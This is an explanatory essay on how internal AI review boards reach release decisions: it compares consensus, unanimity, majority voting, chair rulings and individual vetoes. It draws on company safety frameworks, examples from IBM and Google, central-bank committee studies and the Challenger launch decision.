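# How internal AI review boards decide: consensus, unanimity, majority vote and chair decisions

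## What a review board decides and what its decision rule contains

An internal review board is a standing group inside a company that examines a model, product or contract and then approves it, rejects it or advises on it. Its members are normally employees with other jobs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes one at G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. The board's four members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

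An internal AI review board decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Its decision rule turns the members' separate views into one decision, and it has to cover cases where they disagree. The rule may call for consensus, unanimity, a majority vote or a ruling by the chair. The choice affects how many people it takes to stop a release and whether anyone outside the company can find out afterwards who approved it.

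### From the evaluation team to the directors

The board usually faces a go/no-go decision about whether the company may release a model or proceed with a project, but it can give answers other than yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats a deployment decision as covering whether, how and under what conditions a company releases a system. A board might approve a model only for use through the company's own servers, where staff can screen customers and cut off abusers, or it might approve a smaller version first and wait to see how people use it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss both options in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They also suggest that a board could review research publications and advise the directors on partnerships, for instance with a military.

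Not every project needs committee review. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler and Basl, 2019), a guide from the consultancy Accenture and Northeastern University's Ethics Institute, suggests that a company could choose which projects to review by sector, technology or type of activity. The committee would then review a system that makes automated decisions about customers, but not an analysis of waste in the supply chain.

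A case typically starts with the evaluation team, which tests a model for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. The team writes up what the model can do and what safeguards the company plans. The review board reads the reports, questions the people who wrote them, and either decides or sends a recommendation to the executives. The company's directors, who oversee the executives, may have the right to reverse the outcome. OpenAI's published framework describes this whole process, with its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as the review board.

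Amazon's evaluators report a model that crosses a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel, and the senior vice president for the team that developed the model. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the directors or their risk management committee make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues take these arrangements from the companies' own documents, which show what the companies have promised but not necessarily what they do.

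Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A board that votes only on the release has to accept the choices other people made earlier, whatever its voting rule.

### Binding decisions and advice

A board's decision is binding if the company must follow it and advisory if the company may do otherwise. Sandler and Basl describe a range between the two. At one end, staff consult the committee if they wish and treat its findings as recommendations. At the other, staff must consult the committee, and it can halt a product launch until the team has dealt with the problems.

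Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. They argue that a company can bind itself to an outside board by contract, though even then the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is contractual liability. A board of the company's own employees is not a separate party with which the company could sign such a contract. They also note that senior management or the directors can disband an internal board when they like. The only ethics board they could name with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation and sits outside the company. When a company calls its internal board's decisions binding, it is therefore making a promise in its own policy. Staff may take that promise seriously, but the people who made it can usually change it.

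An advisory board still has some leverage. Its members can publish their view or threaten to resign, and other employees or shareholders can take up the cause. Outside members can use this leverage more easily. Schuett and colleagues expect internal members to have less protection from repercussions if they push for something unwelcome, and to depend on good relations with the managers or directors they are trying to persuade. However, internal members can get information more easily and know more about how the company works.

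Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter test, asking who inside the company can stop a system. The power to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns does not count. By that test, a purely advisory board has no control over releases, however good its advice. This seems a sound way to find out who holds power, but it can understate the value of advice. An executive who overrules a written warning is in a different position from one who never received it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept something like this when they say that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is better evidence of control than the number of stops.

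### The parts of a decision rule

Schuett and colleagues expected virtually all boards to decide by voting. Most of the design options they list concern things other than the number of votes required, although people tend to describe a decision rule by that number. Several of these other options can change the result even if no member changes their opinion.

The number of votes a motion needs depends on the share required and on whether that share is of all members or only those present. A majority is more than half, and a qualified majority is some larger share, such as two thirds. On a ten-member board, a majority of all members is six votes. If seven members attend and only those present are counted, four votes are enough. Meta's Oversight Board counts those present. A board with three options (release, restricted release, hold) could also decide by plurality, where the option with the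 most votes wins even if most members voted for something else.

The quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to count. Together with the voting threshold, it determines how few members can approve a release. If a seven-member board has a quorum of four and decides by a majority of those present, three members can approve a release when only four attend. A product manager seeking approval therefore has some reason to care which members are absent.

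A board must also decide who may vote and how to count abstentions. Some members might only advise, and the board could give an outside expert a vote on one issue. Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain, which is awkward inside a company, where members may have built the model under review and may own shares in the firm. Suppose five members attend, two vote for release, one votes against and two abstain. Release has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members present. Schuett and colleagues mention that a member may abstain out of mild disapproval, without wanting to actively oppose the decision. That abstention helps block release if the bylaws require a majority of members present, but has no effect if they require a majority of votes cast.

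A board with an even number of voters, such as G42's with four, can tie. The decision rule may then give the chair a casting vote or require escalation, which means passing the case to a higher person or body. Sandler and Basl also raise the possibility of giving a member a veto, the power of one member or body to stop a decision however the others vote.

Somebody also has to put the case on the agenda. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which can hold extra meetings only at the company's request could not respond adequately to an emergency. Sandler and Basl's sample review process has a subtler version of this problem, because the project team assesses its own proposal and decides which kind of review it needs. Proposals that look harmless get an expedited review, and on research ethics committees a single member can approve such a case. This saves a lot of time, and full review of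 every proposal would probably be unworkable, but the team's opinion of its own project can then determine whether the whole board reviews it or only one person does.

An override is the power of someone outside the board to reverse or ignore its decision. Schuett and colleagues suggest a contract under which the company's directors could override an ethics board only with the same voting majority the board had reached. A unanimous decision would then be much harder to override than a four-to-three one, so board members who expected the directors to object would have a reason to seek more votes than they needed.

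The remaining part of the decision rule is the default, which determines whether a release waits or goes ahead if the board reaches no decision. It's easy to leave out of a charter because people who set up a board expect it to reach decisions.

### Four rules and two defaults

Consensus means a decision that no member continues to oppose, usually without a formal vote. A member with doubts can choose not to object. Unanimity is stricter because every member has to express approval, and silence doesn't count. Under majority voting, more than half of the votes is enough. A chair decision is a ruling by the chair or co-chairs, either in every case or only when the members disagree. Companies can combine these rules, for example by seeking consensus and letting the chair rule if it fails. The table shows each rule separately for a board of seven with everyone present.

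| Rule | The board has decided when | To stop a release that waits for approval | To stop a release that goes ahead unless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | no member still objects | one member who keeps objecting | a proposal to block that no member keeps opposing |
| Unanimity | all seven say yes | one member who withholds a yes | all seven voting to block |
| Majority | four say yes | four members who withhold a yes | four voting to block |
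| Chair decision | the chair rules | the chair | the chair |

The unanimity row covers two different defaults, and a company using either could truthfully tell the public that its board decides by unanimity. If the company may release a model only after unanimous approval, one member who doubts that the model is safe can stop the release, even when the other six think it is safe. If the company may release unless the board votes unanimously to block, the model goes out even when six members think it is dangerous and only one thinks it is fine.

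If a board has *n* members and needs *k* votes to depart from the default, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can preserve the default by withholding their votes. On a seven-member board, preserving the default takes one member under unanimity (*k* = 7), three under a two-thirds majority (*k* = 5), and four under a simple majority (*k* = 4), which is as many as it takes to depart from it. So under a simple majority, the default makes no difference when the number of members is odd and all of them vote yes or no. The default does matter if one of the seven abstains and the rest split three to three, or if the meeting falls short of its quorum.

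Schuett and colleagues warn that if the necessary majority or the quorum is too high, the board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the default. Where releases wait for approval, inaction stops the release, and the danger is a wrongful block, meaning that the company holds back a model that was safe to release. Where releases go ahead unless someone objects, inaction allows the release, and the danger is a wrongful release, meaning that the company releases a model that should have been stopped. How often each error happens also depends on how good the members' judgement is and how much their errors coincide.

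If an advisory board can't agree on a warning, the release can usually go ahead, unless the company has committed to wait for the board's advice. If the concern is unsafe releases, a demanding threshold for agreement may look rigorous, but it does the most harm in an advisory board because it makes warnings harder to issue.

Bodies that handle serious physical risk tend to wait for approval by default. In the United States, research on human subjects that comes under an institutional review board, the committee that protects participants, may not begin until the board approves it. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll every station and one "no-go" holds the launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same default: its hypothetical developer develops, releases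 or uses a model only after judging the risk acceptable. Under the framework, if a model can do advanced AI research, a governance board and a third-party organisation should also both approve the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, before the company uses the model internally.

The best argument for waiting is that a company can more easily undo a mistaken delay than a mistaken release. It can release next month a model that it held back today, but it may be unable to recall one that outsiders have already copied or misused. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that an irreversible decision can be controlled only if someone can prevent it beforehand. Sandler and Basl, however, think that a power to withhold approval may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, and that it could be burdensome and inefficient elsewhere. These positions are compatible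 if the default varies with the stakes. But then somebody has to classify each project, which again raises the question of who sets the agenda.

### What companies publish about their rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, including internal and external oversight mechanisms, among the features that company policies share. Details of how oversight bodies vote are much harder to find than these general commitments to oversight.

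In the most thorough recent survey, Stelling and colleagues scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. These frameworks are the public documents in which AI developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for defining how they make go/no-go decisions, and six scored 75%, but the survey concludes that it is "not clear who has final decision or veto rights". Both findings can be true because a framework can name the executive who signs off on a release without saying whether anyone else could block it. The survey's discussion of governance reports no vote threshold or quorum for any of the companies. Only G42 had a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

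Companies can also publish less detail in later versions of their frameworks. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils involved in governance, but version 3.0 replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority.

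Stelling and colleagues based these scores on documents rather than meeting minutes, and they acknowledge that a company may have stronger procedures than it discloses. A board could have a quorum, a voting threshold and a tie-break in an internal charter that no outsider has seen. Some of the scores are also out of date, because they are based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, now lists version 3.4.

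Regulation may lead companies to disclose a little more. Under METR's template, which follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's report on each model must describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. A full description would have to mention the board and its rule. But the report goes to regulators such as the EU's AI Office, and the template commits developers to publishing summaries only "as necessary".

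## Consensus, with disputes passed to the co-chairs

A board that decides by consensus works on a proposal until no member continues to oppose it. Some disputes never end that way, so the board also needs another way to settle them, such as letting the co-chairs decide. A member who keeps objecting then can't hold up a release alone, because her objection only moves the decision from the whole board to the two co-chairs.

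### From proposal to ruling

Suppose a company's product team proposes to sell any business customer a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording. The team circulates its test results and planned safeguards. At the meeting, the board's lawyer objects that a customer could copy the voice of someone who never agreed to it. The chair asks her what would settle the objection, so she has to be specific. The team can then try to show that she is mistaken or change the proposal, for example by requiring customers to prove that the speaker consented.

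The chair reads out the amended proposal and asks whether anyone still objects. If nobody does, the board has approved the tool, and the consent check becomes a condition of the approval. If the lawyer still objects, the board can ask for more evidence and meet again, escalate the case to senior executives, or ask the co-chairs to decide.

The board's charter must specify who judges whether the product team has answered the lawyer's objection. Letting the lawyer judge comes close to giving her a personal veto, while letting the chair judge allows him to declare a consensus while she still objects. The charter must also specify how long the board has to try for consensus before the co-chairs step in, and whether they may impose conditions that no member proposed.

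Two co-chairs may also disagree with each other, and so can any two people who share a final decision. For example, in the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, deployment questions went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for reducing catastrophic risk.

### Why a company might want consensus

On a seven-member board with majority voting, four members who agree can approve a release without answering the other three's objections, which consensus would require them to do. This matters most when members know different things. A privacy lawyer, for example, may be the only member who has noticed a problem, and in a majority vote she would be one against six.

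Francesca Rossi, who co-chairs IBM's review board, argues in the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022) that a group made up only of technologists, or only of philosophers or sociologists, cannot properly discuss AI ethics. If a company appoints a mixed board for that reason, it makes little sense to let the largest profession outvote the others.

Consensus also gives members a reason to look for conditions that everyone can accept. Under majority vote, members who already have enough votes gain nothing by offering restrictions. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, for example, arrived at conditions after a long discussion. According to a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal (2021), the panel debated a voice-copying product called Custom Neural Voice for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. In February 2021 it allowed a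 full release, on conditions that included verifying the speaker's consent and having a team with specially trained staff approve purchases. The report does not give the panel's decision rule, so the case is evidence about negotiation rather than about consensus specifically. A company whose competitors already sell a similar product may also be unwilling to wait two years.

The remaining argument for consensus concerns how decisions are implemented. Rossi says that the members of IBM's board are the top people in their divisions, so they can go back and implement what the board decides. The advisory organisation BSR also suggests, in *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, that internal members can strengthen buy-in. Both points would hold under majority voting too. But under consensus, no division head has to implement a decision they still oppose,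 which matters because an executive who lost a vote has many ways to implement the result slowly.

The executive whose cooperation the board most needs often has the most to gain from the release and may agree only to weak conditions. The people the product affects take no part in the discussion. Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with such broad consequences on their own, even when their committees agree.

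### IBM's board

IBM gave its AI Ethics Board a mandate in 2019 and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study by the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, describes IBM's approach in the board's early years. In a summary with the same title, Ganapini (2021) quotes the board's original purpose, which was to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development and use of AI. She discloses that she was working with a research team led by Rossi at the time.

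Rossi says the board was at first mainly a place for divisions to discuss AI ethics and learn what the others were doing. IBM later restructured it to make decisions that the divisions would adopt. By early 2022 she was describing it as the body that made all the company's decisions about AI ethics.

A team that wants to deliver a risky AI product to a client first talks to a focal point, an employee who represents the board in that part of the business. If the focal point sees enough risk, the whole board discusses the product. According to Rossi, the board can then approve the product as it stands, approve it on the condition that the contract restricts how the client uses it, or refuse it because of the technology, the use or the client.

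In a five-year review of the board, IBM (2024) says the assessment also covers the data behind the technology, where the client will deploy it, who will use it, and unintended harmful secondary uses. The focal points reduce risks themselves and forward projects to the board only "as necessary". In slides from the same year, IBM marks board review "as required". The board's rule therefore applies only to cases that a focal point chooses to forward. If a focal point clears a project by mistake, the members who might have objected never see it.

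One case that did reach the board came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client asked IBM to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, then a co-chair, told Reuters that the board of about 20 department leaders declined because they concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy. Reuters does not report whether anyone disagreed or how the board reached its decision.

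The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of senior leaders, oversees the board and helps set the company's tolerance for risk. In an article on its governance framework, IBM also mentions a "CPO AI Ethics Project Office" that helps draw up the board's agendas. The name suggests that the office belonged to the chief privacy officer, who was one of the two co-chairs. If so, a co-chair could influence which cases the board discussed, regardless of her powers in a dispute.

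IBM does not explain in these documents when, if ever, the co-chairs may decide alone. The five-year review, the governance article and the current page naming Betsy Greytok and Rossi as co-chairs give no voting threshold, quorum or tie-break, and describe no ruling by the co-chairs. The closest statement is in IBM's biography of Rossi, which credits the board with helping research, business and policy units "to reach consensus on critical AI ethics issues". That consensus is between parts of the company, and a board could also bring it about by voting.

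IBM's board may well work by consensus, since its members are senior people who have to cooperate afterwards. A dispute they could not settle might go to the co-chairs, but it seems at least as likely to go to the Policy Advisory Committee, because that committee's members outrank the board. This is an inference from the organisation chart, and IBM could have a different internal rule.

### Google Cloud's vote on a lending project

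In September 2020, Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other businesses, considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. Lemonaid, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, reviewed the deal. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on two of Google Cloud's ethics committees, told Reuters that Lemonaid's members "unanimously voted against the project" at a meeting in October. They feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination.

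The committee voted, and nobody voted for the project. The report does not give the number of votes needed. A majority rule and a rule requiring every member to approve would both have produced this refusal. The chair might also have sought consensus and held a vote only to confirm it. The unanimous result is therefore weak evidence of which rule the committee used.

It's also hard to tell whether the vote reflected 20 independent judgements, because Reuters does not report how many members attended, whether the ballot was secret or who spoke first. Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, so its members probably expected this one to be rejected too.

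The committee went further and adopted a policy of refusing all deals related to creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on the bias problem. Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a broader ruling. This somewhat supports the argument about implementation, because the sales side evidently valued a clear policy, even one that closed off a market Google thought could be worth billions of dollars a year.

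Lemonaid reviewed systems that individual customers wanted Google to build, while a second committee, Iced Tea, reviewed general building blocks that many customers could use. Kahn (2022) describes both in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, based on an interview with Andrew Moore, who then ran Google Cloud's AI business. For software that checks whether factory workers wear safety equipment, Moore said Iced Tea might ask questions such as whether managers could use it to obstruct a union. Kahn gives no voting rule for either committee.

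### Google's current review bodies

Google's latest progress report on responsible AI now describes a different set of bodies (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", and applications built on those models go through separate launch reviews and expert risk reviews. An AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements these forums.

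The word "approves" suggests that the forum makes a decision rather than a recommendation, and that a release waits for that decision. However, Google's description of the forum does not cover how members vote, what happens if they disagree or who can overrule them.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also has co-chairs: Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the council as a longstanding internal review group that evaluates research and projects against Google's AI Principles.

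These descriptions leave the relation between the two bodies unclear. The council might advise the Launch Review forum, hear disputes from it or handle different cases. Having co-chairs does not mean that the council seeks consensus, or that Ibrahim and King can settle a disagreement themselves. A chair may do no more than run meetings and set the agenda.

Companies commonly keep such details private. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) drew on interviews about internal AI governance in several industries, including finance and health, and found that any existing policies and procedures were generally available only to company staff.

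### Silence and the expected ruling

The main objection to consensus is that a chair cannot tell whether silence means agreement. When she asks for remaining objections and hears none, some members may agree, but others may not have read the papers, may think the argument is already lost, or may not want to annoy a colleague who will soon review their own project.

Reviewing documents asynchronously makes this problem worse. Four interviewees in the study of algorithm review boards, all from finance or health, described a mostly asynchronous process in which members review technical reports and a smaller team meets when needed. A missing reply could then mean that a member consents or that they haven't opened the file. A board can solve this by requiring an explicit yes from every member, but that is a unanimity rule.

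Reviewers' objections can also fail to reach the people who decide, as reportedly happened in Google's 2023 review of its Bard chatbot. Asking members to write down their objections before they meet helps prevent this and makes silence easier to interpret.

Another problem with letting the co-chairs rule is that members can predict the ruling and bargain accordingly. The possible outcomes for the voice-copying tool can be scored from 0 (release with no conditions) to 10 (refusal). The lawyer wants a high score, the product team wants 0, and everyone expects the co-chairs to impose conditions that score 3.

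Suppose the lawyer would lose some goodwill by forcing a ruling, and she values that goodwill at one point. She will then accept any deal worth 2 or more. Suppose the ruling would also delay the launch, and the product team would accept two points of extra conditions to avoid the delay. The team will then agree to anything up to 5. The members reach a "consensus" somewhere between 2 and 5, even though the lawyer may believe the company should not sell the tool at all.

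The range of terms both sides would accept depends on the ruling they expect from the co-chairs and on what each side loses by waiting for it. A lawyer who doesn't mind conflict can win stricter conditions from a team with a deadline. A junior lawyer facing a team in no hurry may accept weaker conditions than the co-chairs would have imposed, and in both cases the minutes would show no opposition.

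The discussion can still affect the decision. If the co-chairs are undecided, or the lawyer knows something that would change their minds, she has reason to argue. Co-chairs who want to hear such arguments would do well to withhold their own views until the other members have spoken.

### Evidence from central banks

AI companies publish too few decisions for anyone to measure how common these problems are, but central bank committees set interest rates at regular meetings and announce each result. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, used such decisions to compare four models of how a committee might work. In the consensus model, changing the interest rate takes more than a simple majority. In the simple-majority model, the committee adopts the rate preferred by its middle member. In the other two models, the chair either chooses the rate alone or controls which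 proposal the members vote on.

The consensus and majority models predict different decisions. Suppose the five members of a committee prefer rates of 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75 and 3 per cent, and consensus requires four votes for any change. If the current rate is between 2.25 and 2.75 per cent, no change can get four votes. If it is 3.5 per cent, four members will support a cut to 2.75, but only three want to go lower. A simple majority would cut it to 2.5. Consensus therefore leads to smaller changes and longer periods without change, while a dominant chair would set the rate he preferred.

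Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted the models to decisions by the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Sweden's Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best for all five, although the banks have different formal procedures. The Bank of England's committee, for instance, decides by majority vote. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia attribute the similarity to unwritten rules and informal procedures that the committees share.

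This is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. If members usually went along with the chair, the model in which he chooses the rate himself should have fitted better. But the study's conclusions about members' behaviour are based on the rates they set, which cannot show whether a particular member kept quiet about a doubt. Its "consensus" is also looser than the definition used for review boards, since a committee that needs four votes out of five can ignore one determined opponent.

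The finding about formal procedures may matter more for AI companies. If a committee with a majority rule can behave as if it needed broad agreement, then even a published charter would not fully show how an AI review board decides. An outsider would also need a record of the board's decisions.

The consensus model also favours whatever the committee is already doing, so we would expect a board that fits it to hold back new products and leave existing ones on sale. By 2021, Google's Iced Tea committee had blocked 13 new emotion categories for an image-analysis tool, while an existing service released in 2015 that recognised four expressions was still under review. This fits the model's prediction, but there could be other reasons for it, and Google was considering dropping the older service too.

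Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied discussions in the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. In 1993 the committee's members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept verbatim transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then began publishing them after a delay of about five years. The study used software that groups words into topics to compare discussions before and after the change. It focused on less experienced members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations.

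Publication led less experienced members to prepare more thoroughly, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the economy. But they took less part in the back-and-forth over policy, which the study interprets as a sign of conformity. The study also measured a member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member raised. By that measure, the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

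A central bank can correct a bad interest rate at its next meeting, but a company can't always undo the release of an AI model. Central bankers also choose a number on a scale, so they can compromise more easily than a board deciding whether to release a model or hold it back. And the members of an internal review board are employees whose managers may want the product released, whereas a governor of the Federal Reserve has a long fixed term. Board members could therefore be more afraid to contradict the chair than central bankers are, but neither study measured that.

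The US study also compared secret transcripts with published ones, and a company could choose an option between the two. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company record, before it acts, who challenged a decision and what they said. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would learn who was responsible for the decision and whether anyone had challenged it, but not the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being penalized. This might preserve some of the incentive to prepare well while reducing the pressure to conform, though the central-bank studies did not test it.

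## Unanimity and individual vetoes

When co-chairs settle disputes, they can overrule a member who keeps objecting. A member with a veto can stop the release whatever the others think. If releases must wait for approval, a unanimity rule gives every member a veto.

### Why one member might be enough

The case for a veto starts from the difference in harm between releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that a lone objector is right, *H* the harm from the first mistake and *D* the harm from the second. Stopping the release has the better expected result when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*).

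Suppose one board member objects to a release that her six colleagues consider safe. A month's delay would cost $10 million, and a dangerous release would do $10 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if she has more than about one chance in a thousand of being right. Her colleagues' disagreement is some evidence that she is wrong, but they would have to be very reliable to bring that chance below one in a thousand. If all six formed their view from the same evaluation report, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one opinion.

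This argument works best for a temporary veto. If the objector could permanently block a model worth $2 billion, she would need about a one-in-six chance of being right for the veto to be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes the company can use the delay to find out who is right, or at least add safeguards.

A lone objector may also have noticed a danger that she can't yet prove. Under majority rule, she has to persuade several colleagues before the release date, which may be harder than noticing the danger. With a veto, she can stop the release first and look for evidence afterwards.

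### Who holds the veto

A company can give a veto to every member of its board, to a few named officers or to a committee that exercises it by vote. If every member has one, the company is protected even when only one of them notices a danger. An officer's veto protects the company only if that officer notices the danger or listens to someone who did. If a committee holds the veto, a member who objects alone must persuade enough of her colleagues to use it.

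OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave no internal safety staff a veto. Critics worried that the company's leadership could approve a risky model as easily as it could halt one. One proposal would have required four groups to approve a risky deployment or further development past a checkpoint: the Preparedness team, which assessed models; the Safety Advisory Group (SAG); the leadership; and the directors. Any of the four could also have halted work immediately in an emergency. People could still have disagreed with a decision without vetoing it.

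Under that proposal, a lone member of the SAG might still have been unable to stop a model. The SAG would have needed its own rule for withholding approval, and under majority rule she would have had to persuade half of her colleagues. A narrower proposal would have given vetoes to the chair of the SAG and the head of the Preparedness team. Either could then have stopped a model that the chief executive considered safe, but an ordinary member would have had to persuade one of them.

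In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which is about military uses of university research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) prefer a committee to a single veto holder. They argue that one person's veto could reflect personal bias, political motives or the institution's own interests. The committee in their sample charter has three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, any faculty member or an outside community representative can start a case. The committee has 30 days to deliberate, and a veto needs five of the eight votes.

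The charter therefore makes it easy to raise an objection and much harder to stop a project. If projects go ahead unless the committee vetoes them, four members, such as the three researchers and the lawyer, can let one proceed by withholding their votes. The two community representatives would be one vote short of a veto even if both ethicists joined them. This is in tension with the paper's argument that objections from affected communities should be able to block projects, not just inform decisions.

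Sahoo and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to argue that a veto makes responsibility enforceable. Without one, the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of *n* people or organisations is *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*, where *α* is the chance that each coordinates with the others. With their default values of 0.95 for *α* and six for *n*, the share is about 13%. With a veto, they assume it is 100%, so the model illustrates their view but is not evidence that vetoes work. It leaves out the possibility that someone with a veto fails to use it.

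### Concessions, delay and appointments

A member whose approval is essential can ask for something in return. Suppose six members of a seven-member board have approved a model and the launch is next week. The seventh could demand more staff for her own team, and an executive might agree to avoid a delay. She might also stall by asking for another test each time one comes back clean. Under OpenAI's current framework, the SAG can't stall a decision, because the leadership can decide without it. Unanimity can also give members strategic reasons to vote against their own judgement.

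A company can limit these abuses by requiring a written reason and an expiry date for each veto. Sahoo and colleagues similarly propose allowing a veto only for risks that the charter defines in advance, letting researchers appeal to a separate board, and having the committee reconsider every veto once a year. They expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest for research that lasts years. That delay matters more to a company that releases several models a year, although it could start the review before it finishes the model.

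Limits of this kind can also stop a lone objector from using the veto. The paper recommends that a veto should require credible, documented risks and high confidence. Someone who has noticed a worrying pattern but has little data might not meet that standard, even though the veto was meant to help people in that position. A better compromise might be to accept weak evidence for a short veto and require stronger evidence to extend it.

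Another objection is that a veto affects who gets the job. If the head of safety can stop any release, executives have a reason to appoint someone who will rarely do so. The choice may then be between an agreeable reviewer with a veto and a more independent reviewer without one.

Suppose the agreeable reviewer has a veto, notices 40% of dangerous models and stops every one she notices. The independent reviewer notices 80% but has to persuade the executives to act. She stops more dangerous models than the agreeable reviewer if she persuades them more than half the time. If she persuades them only a quarter of the time, she stops 20%, half as many as the agreeable reviewer.

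However, executives who ignore warnings are probably also the most likely to choose an agreeable reviewer, so a reviewer's veto may be weakest in the companies that most need it. This is less of a problem if the directors or an outside body appoint the reviewer and the executives can't dismiss her. It is also less of a problem when every board member has a veto, because executives would then have to fill the whole board with agreeable people.

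### The eve of the Challenger launch

Advocates of vetoes sometimes cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. They argue that the engineers could advise on the launch but not stop it. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident supports part of this argument but also contains evidence that some kinds of veto would not have helped.

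NASA reviewed each launch in stages. Contractors certified their own parts in writing, project managers at NASA's centres endorsed them, and the case then went to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds. At about 1 p.m. its managers polled "all appropriate personnel" on whether to try again within 24 hours, and nobody raised a concern about the booster rockets.

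About an hour and a half after NASA took its poll, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, met in Utah to discuss a forecast of a very cold night. They feared that cold would harden the O-rings, which sealed the boosters' joints, and that the rings would then seal too slowly to hold back hot gas.

That evening, Thiokol discussed the problem by phone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Based on the forecast, they would be at about 29°F (−2°C). George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol had something close to a veto.

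Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend a launch.

Mason told the Presidential Commission that he polled only the managers because "we had already established that we were not going to be unanimous". He said everyone had spoken freely and that he could judge how the engineers felt. He thought some of them supported the launch, but when the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked whether any had said they had changed their minds, he answered, "Not per se, no." Mason also agreed that, given Hardy's position, he and his colleagues had in effect made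 the decision to launch.

All four managers were engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*. They may not have agreed at first. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, an engineer who was there, apparently Boisjoly, recalls Mason asking quietly whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

When the call with NASA resumed, one of the managers read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already done all he could and that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. Under a consensus rule, Reinartz could have recorded Boisjoly's silence as agreement.

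Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers after the call. The Los Angeles Times reported that he usually signed the company's consent form but refused that night, so another manager signed it. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that the other manager always signed such documents. Whichever account is right, refusing to sign is not a veto if a colleague can sign instead.

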